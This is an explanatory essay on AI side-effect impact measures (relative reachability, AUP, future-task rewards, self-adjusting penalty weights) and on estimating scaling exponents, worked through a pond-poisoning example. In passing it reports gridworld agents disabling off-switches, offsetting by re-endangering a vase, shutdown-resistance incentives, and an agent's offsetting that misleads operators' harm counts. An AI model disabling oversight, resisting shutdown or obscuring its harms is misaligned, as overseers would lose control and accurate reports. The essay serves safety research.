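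The exponent and the convexity test, H, disagree about thresholds. Well above 9 kilograms of fertilizer, runoff rises in a straight line, so H is zero, while the exponent at 18 kilograms is 2. Below the threshold, runoff is zero and has no exponent, but the convexity test can still give a warning. For a dose of 8 kilograms with Δ = 4, runoff is 0 at 4 kilograms and 3 at 12, so H is 1.5. To calculate this, the agent would need a model that is correct at 12 kilograms, or would have to apply that much and measure the runoff.

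The convexity test also covers decreases in x, which an exponent cap without a floor does not. Varying a board's thickness by 50% either way gives a ratio of 4.1 for its compliance.

Neither method detects a harm that is large but proportional, like that of the second pond chemical, or one that has already leveled off. Taleb pointed out that harm stops increasing once something is totally broken, and argued that any smooth response with a ceiling must eventually become concave. After a poison has killed nearly all the fish, H is close to zero or negative. Response shapes can differ even among cancer drugs. *Working With Convex Responses* (2022) notes that methods for choosing doses of conventional chemotherapy may not suit newer targeted drugs, whose response levels off at doses with little toxicity.

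Both loopholes also remain open. If the agent describes a 10-kilogram dose as z = 1,000 and varies z by 50%, H becomes −0.3, and the dose no longer looks fragile. If the agent varies the hundredth 1-kilogram dose by 50%, H is only 0.75, although that dose adds 298 to the harm.

An exponent cap differs from the convexity test mainly in its purpose, which is to bound the harm at a larger dose. A valid cap does this when combined with a reference measurement. In the convexity test, a positive H shows that variation around the planned dose increases the expected harm, but it doesn't bound the harm beyond x + Δ.

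Taleb and colleagues applied the test to a simulated slump at twelve large US banks, where f was each bank's capital ratio, so a negative H meant fragility. Bank 3 came through the slump better than six of the others. But cutting total growth by a further 3 percentage points lowered its capital ratio by another 4.0 points, while adding 3 points raised it by only 2.3, which made it the most fragile of the twelve to changes in growth. Bank 6, which suffered the second-largest loss in the slump, ranked only eighth for fragility. In a separate exercise on the public debt of seven countries, a drop in growth always added more debt than an equal rise removed.

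These results show that the bend in a curve can reveal a danger that its height does not. But Taleb and colleagues did not check whether the fragile banks later got into trouble, so the results don't show that the test predicts failures. Taleb and Douady also acknowledged that the test cannot detect an important variable missing from the model.

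## Comparison with existing impact measures

Existing impact measures quantify how much an agent changes the world, which an exponent does not. To compare them on one case, suppose the pond holds 20,000 fish and one unit of harm is one dead fish. A 10-kilogram dose then kills 20 fish and a 100-kilogram dose kills 10,100. Unless stated otherwise, the fish don't breed and nobody can replace them.

### Distance from a world without the AI

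Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world in which an AI is running with the world in which it never switched on. To make the second world a real possibility, designers could send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would then pick a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and round the values. Each combination of rounded values is one coarse description of the world, w. The penalty is the largest difference in probability:

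R = max over w of |P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off)|

The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of these variables. Because the formula compares probabilities, unpredictable knock-on effects add little to the penalty.

Suppose the only variable in the pond example is the number of fish, and the AI can predict it exactly. The penalty then depends heavily on how the designer rounds the count. Without rounding, the penalty is 1 for a dose of either 10 or 100 kilograms, because in both cases the count is certain to differ from 20,000. If the designer rounds to the nearest thousand, the penalty for 10 kilograms drops to 0 and the penalty for 100 kilograms stays at 1.

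The formula also becomes less sensitive as variables are added. With thirty more independent variables, each as random as a coin toss, every combination has a probability of about one in a billion. The largest difference is then also about one in a billion, even if the AI kills every fish. Adding up the differences over all combinations would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein mentioned that "softer" versions of the maximum might work. They also sketched other measures, including one based on how much the AI's existence changes the expected value of many different utility functions, but they ran no experiments.

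Armstrong and Levinstein described how several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. In their example, people want to deflect an asteroid with a laser. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each acts as if the other were switched off. Neither expects the laser to hit, so each counts its own impact as low. This is a clever way to get useful work out of such systems, but a hundred agents that ignored one another could each add a kilogram to the pond. Armstrong and Levinstein listed accumulation across AIs as a known problem and suggested making the AIs indifferent to one another, but in the pond example that indifference seems to cause the problem.

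### Loss of reachable states

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how many possible states of the world an agent puts out of reach. The reachability of state z from state s is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes distant states count for less. (If N is uncertain, the formula uses the average of γᴺ.) An unreachable state scores 0. The deviation from a baseline state b is the average loss over all states:

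d = average over z of max(reach(b, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

In Krakovna and colleagues' box test, pushing the box into a corner made more states unreachable than pushing it sideways, so the agent took the safer, slightly longer route.

For the pond, let a state be the number of living fish, from 0 to 20,000, and let γ be 1. A 10-kilogram dose leaves 19,980 fish, and the number can never rise again, so 20 of the 20,001 states become unreachable and the penalty is 0.001. A 100-kilogram dose makes 10,100 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.505. The penalty is proportional to the number of dead fish, which is close to ideal.

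Now suppose a state records which fish are alive, and the agent could net any fish it chose. Killing one fish rules out the half of the states in which that fish lives, and killing a second rules out half of the rest. The penalty is 0.5 for one dead fish, 0.999999 for 20 and practically 1 for 10,100, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer 10 kilograms to 100. Only the description of the pond has changed. An exponent cap has a similar weakness if the agent is allowed to describe its dose as x³.

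The exact calculation also requires the reachability between every pair of states, which means about 400 million pairs for a pond described only by its number of fish. Krakovna and colleagues considered this impractical beyond gridworlds, which are small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. They suggested using a set of representative states and giving more weight to states that people value.

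### Ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its task and penalized any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ · penalty / scale

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing. The designer does not need to know the right goals. Turner and colleagues reasoned that spilled paint or broken equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer failed to specify.

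Suppose the pond agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth up to 1 point: keeping the fish alive, keeping the 100 kilograms of chemical in the store, and painting a fence. A 10-kilogram dose lowers the score on the first goal by 0.001 points and on the second by 0.1, and doesn't affect the third. Dividing the total loss by the scale of 3 gives a penalty of 0.034. A 100-kilogram dose lowers the first two scores by 0.505 and 1, which gives a penalty of 0.50. The larger dose kills 505 times as many fish but has only about 15 times the penalty, because most of the penalty comes from using up the chemical.

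Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty unchanged only if the designer rescales every goal by the same factor. If the first goal earned one point per fish instead of at most one point in total, it would outweigh the other two, and the ratio between the penalties would rise from 15 to about 500.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, mostly with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, though as few as five could be enough:

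| Side effect to avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | avoided | avoided | caused |
| Bumping into a person | avoided | avoided | caused |
| Disabling the off-switch | avoided | caused | caused |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | avoided | caused | avoided |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | avoided | avoided | avoided |

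The off-switch result comes from penalizing increases as well as decreases in what the agent can attain. An agent that expects to be switched off can pursue no goals afterwards, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can attain, and a penalty on decreases alone does not count that change. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and also penalized increases, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for auxiliary goals. The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without a model still disabled the switch.

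*Conservative Agency* used worlds with dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and a hidden score recorded how much it disturbed fragile green patterns. There was only one auxiliary goal. To define its reward, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number was the auxiliary reward.

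With this penalty, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects of an ordinary learning agent, depending on the task. In the hardest task, where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of the ordinary agent's side effects and earned 11% more reward. In another task, it earned less reward than the ordinary agent. A much simpler penalty, based on how many cells differed from their starting state, limited side effects as well or better in the three tasks where little moved by itself, but it reduced reward more. When cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

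These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the agents were small networks learning simple games. They did show that a designer can get some protection without listing the side effects. But the protection applied to what the agent had learned by the end of training, and the agent could still make harmful mistakes during training, when it might take a hundred thousand random actions that are harmless in a game but would do damage on a pond.

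### Reward for possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the reason people mind side effects, which is that they may want something else done later in the same place. Their agent earned an extra reward for leaving future tasks achievable. Each future task was to reach one goal state, and all goal states were equally likely:

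extra reward ∝ average over goals of γᴺ

In this form, the reward gave the agent in the sushi restaurant a reason to take the dish off the belt, because some future tasks might involve the dish. The second version therefore imagined a reference agent that had done nothing so far and was now pursuing the same goal:

extra reward ∝ average over goals of γ^max(N, N′)

N′ is the number of steps the reference agent would need. The real agent's reward depends on N′ or the number of steps it needs itself, whichever is larger. If the reference agent needs three steps and the real agent needs five, the reward depends on five. If the real agent needs only two, the reward still depends on three, so the agent gains nothing by making goals easier than they would have been. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so N′ is infinite for any goal involving that dish, and the agent has no reason to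 interfere with it.

Krakovna and colleagues showed that this measure gives the same incentives as relative reachability when actions have predictable results. The pond results are therefore the same, and they still depend on how the designer describes the states. The discount factor matters if the damage is reversible. Suppose the agent can restock 100 fish a week and γ is 0.99 per week. After a 10-kilogram dose, it can refill the pond in a week, so the goal of a full pond keeps 99% of its value. After a 100-kilogram dose, it needs 101 weeks, and the goal keeps 36%. With γ = 1, both doses would count as harmless.

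In gridworld tests, calculating the extra reward exactly with the reference agent prevented every side effect tested, but the calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. Approximating the reward with a neural network worked on that puzzle, but the agent still caused about one side effect per game, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

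*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, keeps the structure of AUP but replaces the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions. A function might be a smaller language model that rates how honest an action is, or a rule of thumb. The penalty for action a is

Δ = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious fallback action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of usefulness. After each action, the system updates the weight:

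new λ = old λ + η · (loss − target)

The loss is 1 for a violation, 0 for no violation, or something in between. The target is the violation rate the user will tolerate, and η sets the step size. With η = 0.1 and a target of 5%, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss ends up at or below the target, whatever situations the agent meets, if the fallback causes no loss, every other action has a positive penalty, and the system observes each loss.

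They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played *Hero of Kendrickstone*, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust:

| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
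| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 |

At the 15% target, violations fell by about 41% without reducing reward. The stricter targets did lower reward. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged how many violations each option involved. The system used these counts both to choose the fallback and to calculate the loss, so it could not correct for violations the model missed.

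This method removes the need to guess λ, but it adjusts λ only after violations happen. In these runs λ started at zero, which in the pond example would mean choosing the full 100 kilograms first and raising λ after the fish had died. A designer could start with a higher λ, but would have to guess its value. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

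### The measures side by side

On the pond, the measures differ most in how much they distinguish a small dose from a large one:

| Quantity | 10 kg | 100 kg | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead fish | 20 | 10,100 | 505 |
| Distance from a world without the AI (exact fish count) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability (number of fish) | 0.001 | 0.505 | 505 |
| Relative reachability (which fish are alive) | 0.999999 | 1 | 1 |
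| AUP (three goals) | 0.034 | 0.50 | 15 |
| Scaling exponent | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.5 |

The exponent differs little between the two doses, so it makes a poor penalty, but it is useful for prediction. Given that 10 kilograms killed 20 fish, the operators can calculate that 100 kilograms will kill at most 20,000, all the fish in the pond, provided the exponent does not exceed 3 between those doses. The impact measures can score the larger dose only if the agent's model already predicts its effects.

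They also differ in what the designer has to supply and in which effects they cover:

| Measure | What someone must model | Baseline | Sensitive to | Irreversible effects | Delayed effects | Accumulated effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein | Probabilities of many variables | World without the AI | Choice and rounding of variables | No special treatment | Included if the variables cover later dates | Included for one AI, missed across several |
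| Relative reachability | Steps between all pairs of states | Starting state or inaction | Description of states | Heaviest penalty | Need a forecast if the baseline restarts at each step | Included |
| AUP | Best attainable reward for each goal | Inaction at each step | Relative units of the goals | Penalized if they affect a goal | Need a forecast | Penalties add up over steps |
| Future-task reward | Steps to each goal | Inaction from the start | Description of goals | Largest loss of reward | Included once they occur | Included |
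| Self-adjusting weight | Overseers' scores and the losses | Safe fallback action | Units of the scores | Only if overseers score them | Only if overseers foresee them | Only if overseers know the running total |
| Exponent cap | Growth of harm up to the planned dose | None for the exponent, but one for the reference action | Choice of parameter and its zero, but not its units | No special treatment | Missed if they come after the reference measurement | Only if the dose is cumulative |

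### Baselines and offsetting

An agent offsets when it undoes the results of its own actions, and a baseline can encourage offsetting that is undesirable. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase was a deviation from the baseline. Under several of the penalties they tried, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

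AUP avoids this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment instead of doing nothing from the start. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it alone adds no penalty. But a stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for useful offsetting. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will blow over a vase indoors if the door stays open. If the penalty includes forecast effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

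Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the purpose of each task. Keeping the vase on the belt intact was the goal, while opening the door was only a means to an end. Agents should undo the means and preserve the results, but neither baseline distinguishes the two. One proposed remedy is to use inaction from the start as the baseline and keep rewarding the agent as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues objected that this could also reward harmful side effects that come after completion, that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent with continuing rewards has a reason to resist shutdown. They regarded offsetting as unsolved.

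An exponent cap avoids some of these problems. It compares a larger dose with a smaller one, so an agent gains nothing by restoring the world to what it would have been and has no reason to take the sushi off the belt. It also does not treat inaction as safe. A self-driving car could use ordinary driving at 50 km/h as its reference action, which is far more sensible on a highway than using letting go of the wheel.

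Operators still need a baseline to measure the effect of the reference action. To know how many fish the dose killed, they need to know how many there would have been without it. Suppose 15 fish hatch during a 10-kilogram trial that kills 20. Operators who compare the counts before and after find a loss of only 5. With the exponent capped at 3, they calculate that 20 kilograms will kill at most 2³ × 5 = 40 fish, when it will actually kill 100.

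Offsetting can also return in this way. Suppose the agent buys 18 replacement fish after its trial, so that the operators find only 2 missing. With a harm limit of 200 and a cap of 3, the formula for the largest safe dose then gives 46 kilograms instead of 21.5. That dose kills more than 1,000 fish, so 18 replacements make little difference. People want this kind of offsetting, and the agent may not have meant to deceive anyone. The bound would still hold if the agent could replace nine-tenths of the fish after every dose, because the exponent would be unchanged.

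Delays cause the same error. If the chemical takes a month to kill the fish and the operators count the dead ones after a day, they will underestimate the reference harm. A stepwise baseline without a forecast fails similarly, because by the time the fish die, their deaths are part of the baseline.

The cap doesn't help decide which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues described a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. If the mass of waste grows in proportion to production in both reactions, both have an exponent of 1, and a cap wouldn't distinguish them either. Somebody has to choose toxicity as the effect variable.

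### The gap between acceptable and catastrophic plans

Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very heavy penalty and reducing it until the AI does something useful. They warned that a designer might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing and then skip the safe range on the next step.

TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, worked out when this can't happen. (TurnTrout is the forum name of Alexander Turner, who led the work on AUP.) Call 1/λ the impact allowance, so that a larger allowance makes the agent bolder, and let the usefulness of plans run from 0 to 1. If every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least C, the agent cannot choose one until the allowance reaches C. If the reasonable plans have an impact of at most A, and their usefulness varies by g from worst to best, the agent will choose one by the time the allowance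 reaches A/g. The designer therefore has a margin of

C / (A/g) = g · C/A

For example, if catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans and g is 0.3, the margin is 3. The designer could then set the allowance to almost three times the level that guarantees a reasonable plan and still not cause a catastrophe. TurnTrout calls this 2-buffered, because the allowance at which a catastrophe becomes possible exceeds that level by twice its size.

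The margin is only a ratio, so the designer cannot use it to choose a starting allowance. TurnTrout suggested starting with the impact of something trivial, such as making one paperclip, and increasing the allowance in steps of that size. The argument also works only if usefulness has an upper limit. A commenter pointed out that without one, an agent might accept an enormous impact for an even larger gain.

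If the doses are fixed, this margin is wider when side effects grow steeply. Going from 10 to 100 kilograms multiplies a proportional harm by 10 but the pond's harm by 505. If, as before, the agent earns one point per kilogram and loses λ points for each dead fish, it chooses 10 kilograms at an allowance of 4, 20 kilograms at 13, and 100 kilograms only at 301, so a designer who increases the allowance gradually has plenty of time to stop before the agent chooses 100 kilograms.

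By contrast, if a chemical kills exactly 4 fish per kilogram, the agent applies nothing when the allowance is below 4 and all 100 kilograms when it is above 4, because every kilogram has the same trade-off between benefit and harm. No allowance makes it choose a moderate dose. Armstrong and Levinstein feared this jump, and it happens with an exponent of 1, which most exponent caps would permit.

But if the designer defines acceptable and catastrophic by the amount of harm, steep growth narrows the gap between the two doses. Suppose up to 200 dead fish is acceptable and 2,000 is a catastrophe. With the proportional chemical, the catastrophic dose is ten times the largest acceptable one. With the original chemical, those doses are 58 and 26 kilograms, so the catastrophic dose is only 2.2 times the acceptable one. An agent that intended the largest acceptable dose but measured it in kilograms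 instead of pounds would almost reach the catastrophic dose.

With a high exponent, the penalty's weight is easier to set, but mistakes about the dose are more dangerous. TurnTrout's condition deals only with the weight and assumes the agent knows the impact of its plans.

### Exponents as a supplement

A size-based measure and an exponent therefore each partly make up for the other's weaknesses, and using both looks more promising than using a cap alone. The simplest way to combine them is to add a safety margin. If the agent's dose may be up to 10% too high, the designer can multiply the predicted harm by 1.1 raised to the power of the exponent before calculating the penalty. At 20 kilograms, where the exponent is 2.6, this adds 28% to the predicted harm, which matches the actual difference in harm between 20 and 22 kilograms.

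The reference measurement can also help check the agent's model. With a cap of 2, the 20 deaths at 10 kilograms imply at most 2,000 deaths at 100 kilograms. If the model predicts 10,100, then either the cap or the model is wrong, and the agent should not go ahead until somebody finds out which. The bound could also help with TurnTrout's condition. If the reasonable doses go up to 15 kilograms, a cap of 3 limits their harm to 67.5 deaths, about a thirtieth of the 2,000 that count as a catastrophe. The lower limit on catastrophic harm still has to come from another source.

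A designer could also use an impact measure as the effect variable, and would then not have to name a specific harm. Taking the exponent of the total penalty would work poorly, though. In the pond example, the AUP penalty grows with an average exponent of only 1.2 between 10 and 100 kilograms, because the steady penalty for using up the chemical masks the steep rise in dead fish.

Calculating a separate exponent for each auxiliary goal would be better. At 10 kilograms, the dead fish make up only 1% of the AUP penalty, and a designer looking at sizes would probably ignore them. But their exponent is already 2, compared with 1 for the chemical, and at 100 kilograms they make up a third of the penalty. Nobody appears to have tried this. The agent would have to measure how an effect grows while it is still small, when a few fish dying of other causes could change the result.

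## Estimating an exponent from tests

When neither units nor mechanics supply an exponent, somebody has to estimate it by trying the action at several values of x and measuring the side effect each time. The exponent is the slope on a log-log plot, so the usual method is log-log regression, which fits a straight line to the points (ln x, ln y). If u is the distance of a test's ln x from the average ln x, the best-fitting slope is

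estimated α = Σ(u · ln y) / Σu²

Tests far from the average have the most influence on the slope.

### The standard error

Repeated tests at the same dose rarely give exactly the same harm. Suppose ln y scatters around the true line with standard deviation σ, independently in each test. The slope is a weighted sum of the ln y values, and its variance works out to σ²/Σu². With n tests, Σu² equals n·s², where s is the standard deviation of ln x, so

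standard error = σ / (√n · s)

Suppose an agent runs ten tests with a σ of 0.1, or about 10% noise, at doses scattered evenly on a log scale. If the largest dose is twice the smallest, s is about 0.20 and the standard error is about 0.16. If the largest dose is 100 times the smallest, s is about 1.33 and the standard error falls to about 0.024. Reaching that precision within the twofold range would take about 440 tests.

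Running half the tests at each end of the range reduces the standard error further, to about 0.09 in the narrow range and 0.014 in the wide one. But a straight line always fits two doses, so this design cannot show whether the exponent changes between them.

The formula assumes the same percentage error at every dose. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on how AI models improve with scale, cautions against log-log regression because taking logarithms exaggerates errors at small values. If a count of dead fish can be off by one, the error is 50% when two fish die and 1% when a hundred die. A weighted regression, which gives noisier points less influence, reduces this problem. It doesn't help with tests in which no fish die, because zero has no logarithm. Leaving those tests out makes small doses look more harmful than they are, so the estimated exponent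 is too low.

### How the error grows

The extrapolation factor, r, is how many times larger the planned x is than the largest x tested. If the estimated exponent is wrong by δ, the predicted side effect is wrong by a factor of r^δ. For the two sets of ten tests, an error of two standard errors has these effects:

| Extrapolation factor | Prediction off by, tests spanning a factor of 2 | Prediction off by, tests spanning a factor of 100 |
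|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 | 1.4 |

These figures assume that the operators know the harm at the largest tested dose exactly. If they estimate it from the fitted line instead, the factors for a hundredfold extrapolation rise to about 4.8 and 1.4, because an error in the slope tilts the line around the middle of the tested doses and so also shifts the estimate at the largest one.

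To allow for noise, a designer could set the exponent cap two standard errors above the estimate. With an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 0.16, the cap would be 2.32. If the designer allows harm to grow up to tenfold, the agent could then multiply its dose by up to 2.7 instead of 3.2, a modest reduction for the extra safety.

Forecasts of how AI models improve with size have the same weakness. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that uncertainty about an exponent widens a forecast's range of error in proportion to the forecast's logarithmic distance from the tests. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), curves fitted to small models predicted well across one order of magnitude. Predictions from independent sets of 128 training runs agreed closely near the data but differed greatly further out.

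### Changes of regime

More tests reduce the standard error, but they don't help if the exponent changes beyond the tested range. For the pond chemical, whose harm is x + 0.01x³, the exponent at 1 kilogram is 1.02. An agent that tests only doses near 1 kilogram will predict a harm of about 111 at 100 kilograms. The actual harm is 10,100, about 91 times as much. If the agent repeats the tests a million times and fits a power law again, the standard error will shrink but the prediction will still be about 111.

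The agent could fit the correct formula, with a linear and a cubic term, if it knew to include both. But the cubic term makes up only 1% of the harm at 1 kilogram. If each test has 10% noise, the average of a hundred tests at that dose still has an error as large as the cubic term.

Testing up to 10 kilograms helps less than one might expect. Suppose the agent measures the harm at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 kilograms without any noise and fits a power law to the results. The estimated exponent is 1.29, and the fit has an R² of 0.99, meaning that the line accounts for 99% of the variation in ln y. Its predictions are still far too low:

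| Dose (kg) | Actual harm | Predicted from exact tests near 1 kg | Predicted from exact tests at 1 to 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10.6 | 17 |
| 20 | 100 | 21 | 42 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 111 | 335 |

The regression treats the bend in the curve as noise of about 11% and gives a standard error of 0.05. The estimate plus two standard errors is 1.39, less than half the exponent at 100 kilograms.

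The measured harm is above the fitted line at both ends of the range and below it in the middle, which is a warning sign because random noise would not produce such a pattern. Zhao and Ren recommend looking for trends like this before relying on a fit, and checking its predictions against larger tests that were not used to fit it. For example, if the agent fits only the doses from 1 to 5 kilograms, it predicts a harm of 13 at 10 kilograms, but the measured harm is 20, so the fit is unreliable at that dose.

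The agent can also compare exponents from different parts of the range. The average exponent is 1.1 between 1 and 5 kilograms but 1.75 between 6 and 10. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) takes a similar precaution with an exponent that could be estimated from only a few points. Resampling three points gave almost no spread, because a line through so few points can vary little. The paper therefore reports an error based on four points, which reflects the choice of fitting range.

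None of these checks can detect a change in the exponent that begins beyond the largest test. A small extrapolation factor limits the resulting error, provided the exponent doesn't jump. For example, an agent that assumes the exponent stays at 2 between 10 and 20 kilograms underestimates the harm by a fifth, which an ordinary safety margin could cover.

### A disagreement between experts

In the early 2020s, researchers who trained language models disagreed about an exponent that affected very expensive decisions. A language model's size is its number of parameters, which here are the numbers that training adjusts. With a fixed amount of computing power, or compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text, so the best size is somewhere between very small and very large.

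*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and estimated an exponent of about 0.50. If compute increases a thousandfold, the best model size grows 155 times under the first estimate and 32 times under the second, a fivefold difference.

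Hoffmann and colleagues tested their estimate by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It used the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. By then, the older exponent had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several other models.

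Kaplan and colleagues had warned against extrapolating their own power laws too far. At much larger scales, two of the laws contradicted each other, because one predicted better performance from the compute than the other allowed for the available data. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before the point where this conflict begins. They could locate that point only to within a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents moved it so much.

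### Why the estimates differed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the size of each training adjustment changes over time. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other explanations in more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the original result of Kaplan and colleagues, an exponent of 0.88 before a correction for batch size (how much text the model processes per adjustment) lowered it to 0.73. Then they changed the setup step by step. On one of their two datasets, the results were:

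| Setup | Exponent | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the original setup | 0.835 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.999 |
| Last layer's computation included | 0.706 | 0.69–0.72 | 0.998 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to training length | 0.571 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.998 |
| Settings tuned to model size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.997 |

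The learning-rate schedule mattered little, since the last setup agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues without decay. The statistics in the first row look excellent, but the interval is far from the final exponent. The interval accounts for random noise in the measurements but not for mistakes in the setup.

The mistakes mattered because they affected small models more than large ones. Leaving out the last layer, for example, understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smaller ones. An error of the same percentage at every size would have shifted the line on the log-log plot without changing its slope. Operators at a pond would make a similar mistake if they found only half of the dead fish after a 1-kilogram dose but all of them after a 10-kilogram dose. They would overestimate the average exponent by 0.3.

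Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained much of the gap as a change of regime. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, which convert pieces of text into lists of numbers. These are a negligible part of a large model but make up half of one with about 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, left out the embedding parameters and calculated the best model sizes over the range Kaplan and colleagues had studied. The relationship was no longer a power law, but the best-fitting power law had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. For much larger models, the exponent returned to about 0.5.

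Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Their explanation overlaps with that of Porian and colleagues, since both involve parts of the model that matter most at small sizes. But Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song did not identify the problem with the warm-up.

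Pearce and Song found another source of bias in the exponent that relates compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Even the best possible model has some loss, but Kaplan and colleagues left out the constant that accounts for it when they fitted a power law. The same omission would distort an estimate for the pond. If 5 fish die of other causes and the operators count all 25 deaths after a 10-kilogram dose, the exponent at that dose appears to be 1.6 instead of 2.

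The newer estimate also had problems. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, which gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. For the third, they reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455, which excludes the other two estimates. According to Pearce and Song, a later re-analysis, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), corrected minor errors in that fit, and its constants imply an exponent of 0.51. *Chinchilla Scaling* also notes that other researchers have replicated the main finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

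### Guides to better fitting

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected data on 485 language models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to find out which practices work. Their best error was typically about 4% of the loss. Training the same model again from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%, so they did not expect much better.

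They recommend testing at least five models of different sizes. Tests close to the target size generally give better predictions, but several small models can be more useful than one large one, because a single unusual run can distort the fit. In one family of models, they took the exponent for model size from earlier work and predicted the loss of a model with 175 billion parameters. The error was 37% when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion. In another family, predictions for a model 34 times as large were reliable.

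An error of 4% would be too optimistic a target for side effects, because they can change much faster with scale than loss does. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute. If that exponent is wrong by a tenth of its value, a hundredfold extrapolation is off by only 2%. For a harm with an exponent of 3, the same relative error makes the prediction wrong by a factor of 4.

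Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far scaling laws extrapolate. Most of the papers they surveyed did not report any meaningful check of their scaling law, and only 19 of the 51 provided analysis code. When Li and colleagues refitted their own data without models above about 100 million parameters, the recommended balance between model size and data shifted considerably. They propose a checklist covering the formula, the range of models, the data collected and the fitting procedure. Operators could ask an agent for the same information before accepting its exponent.

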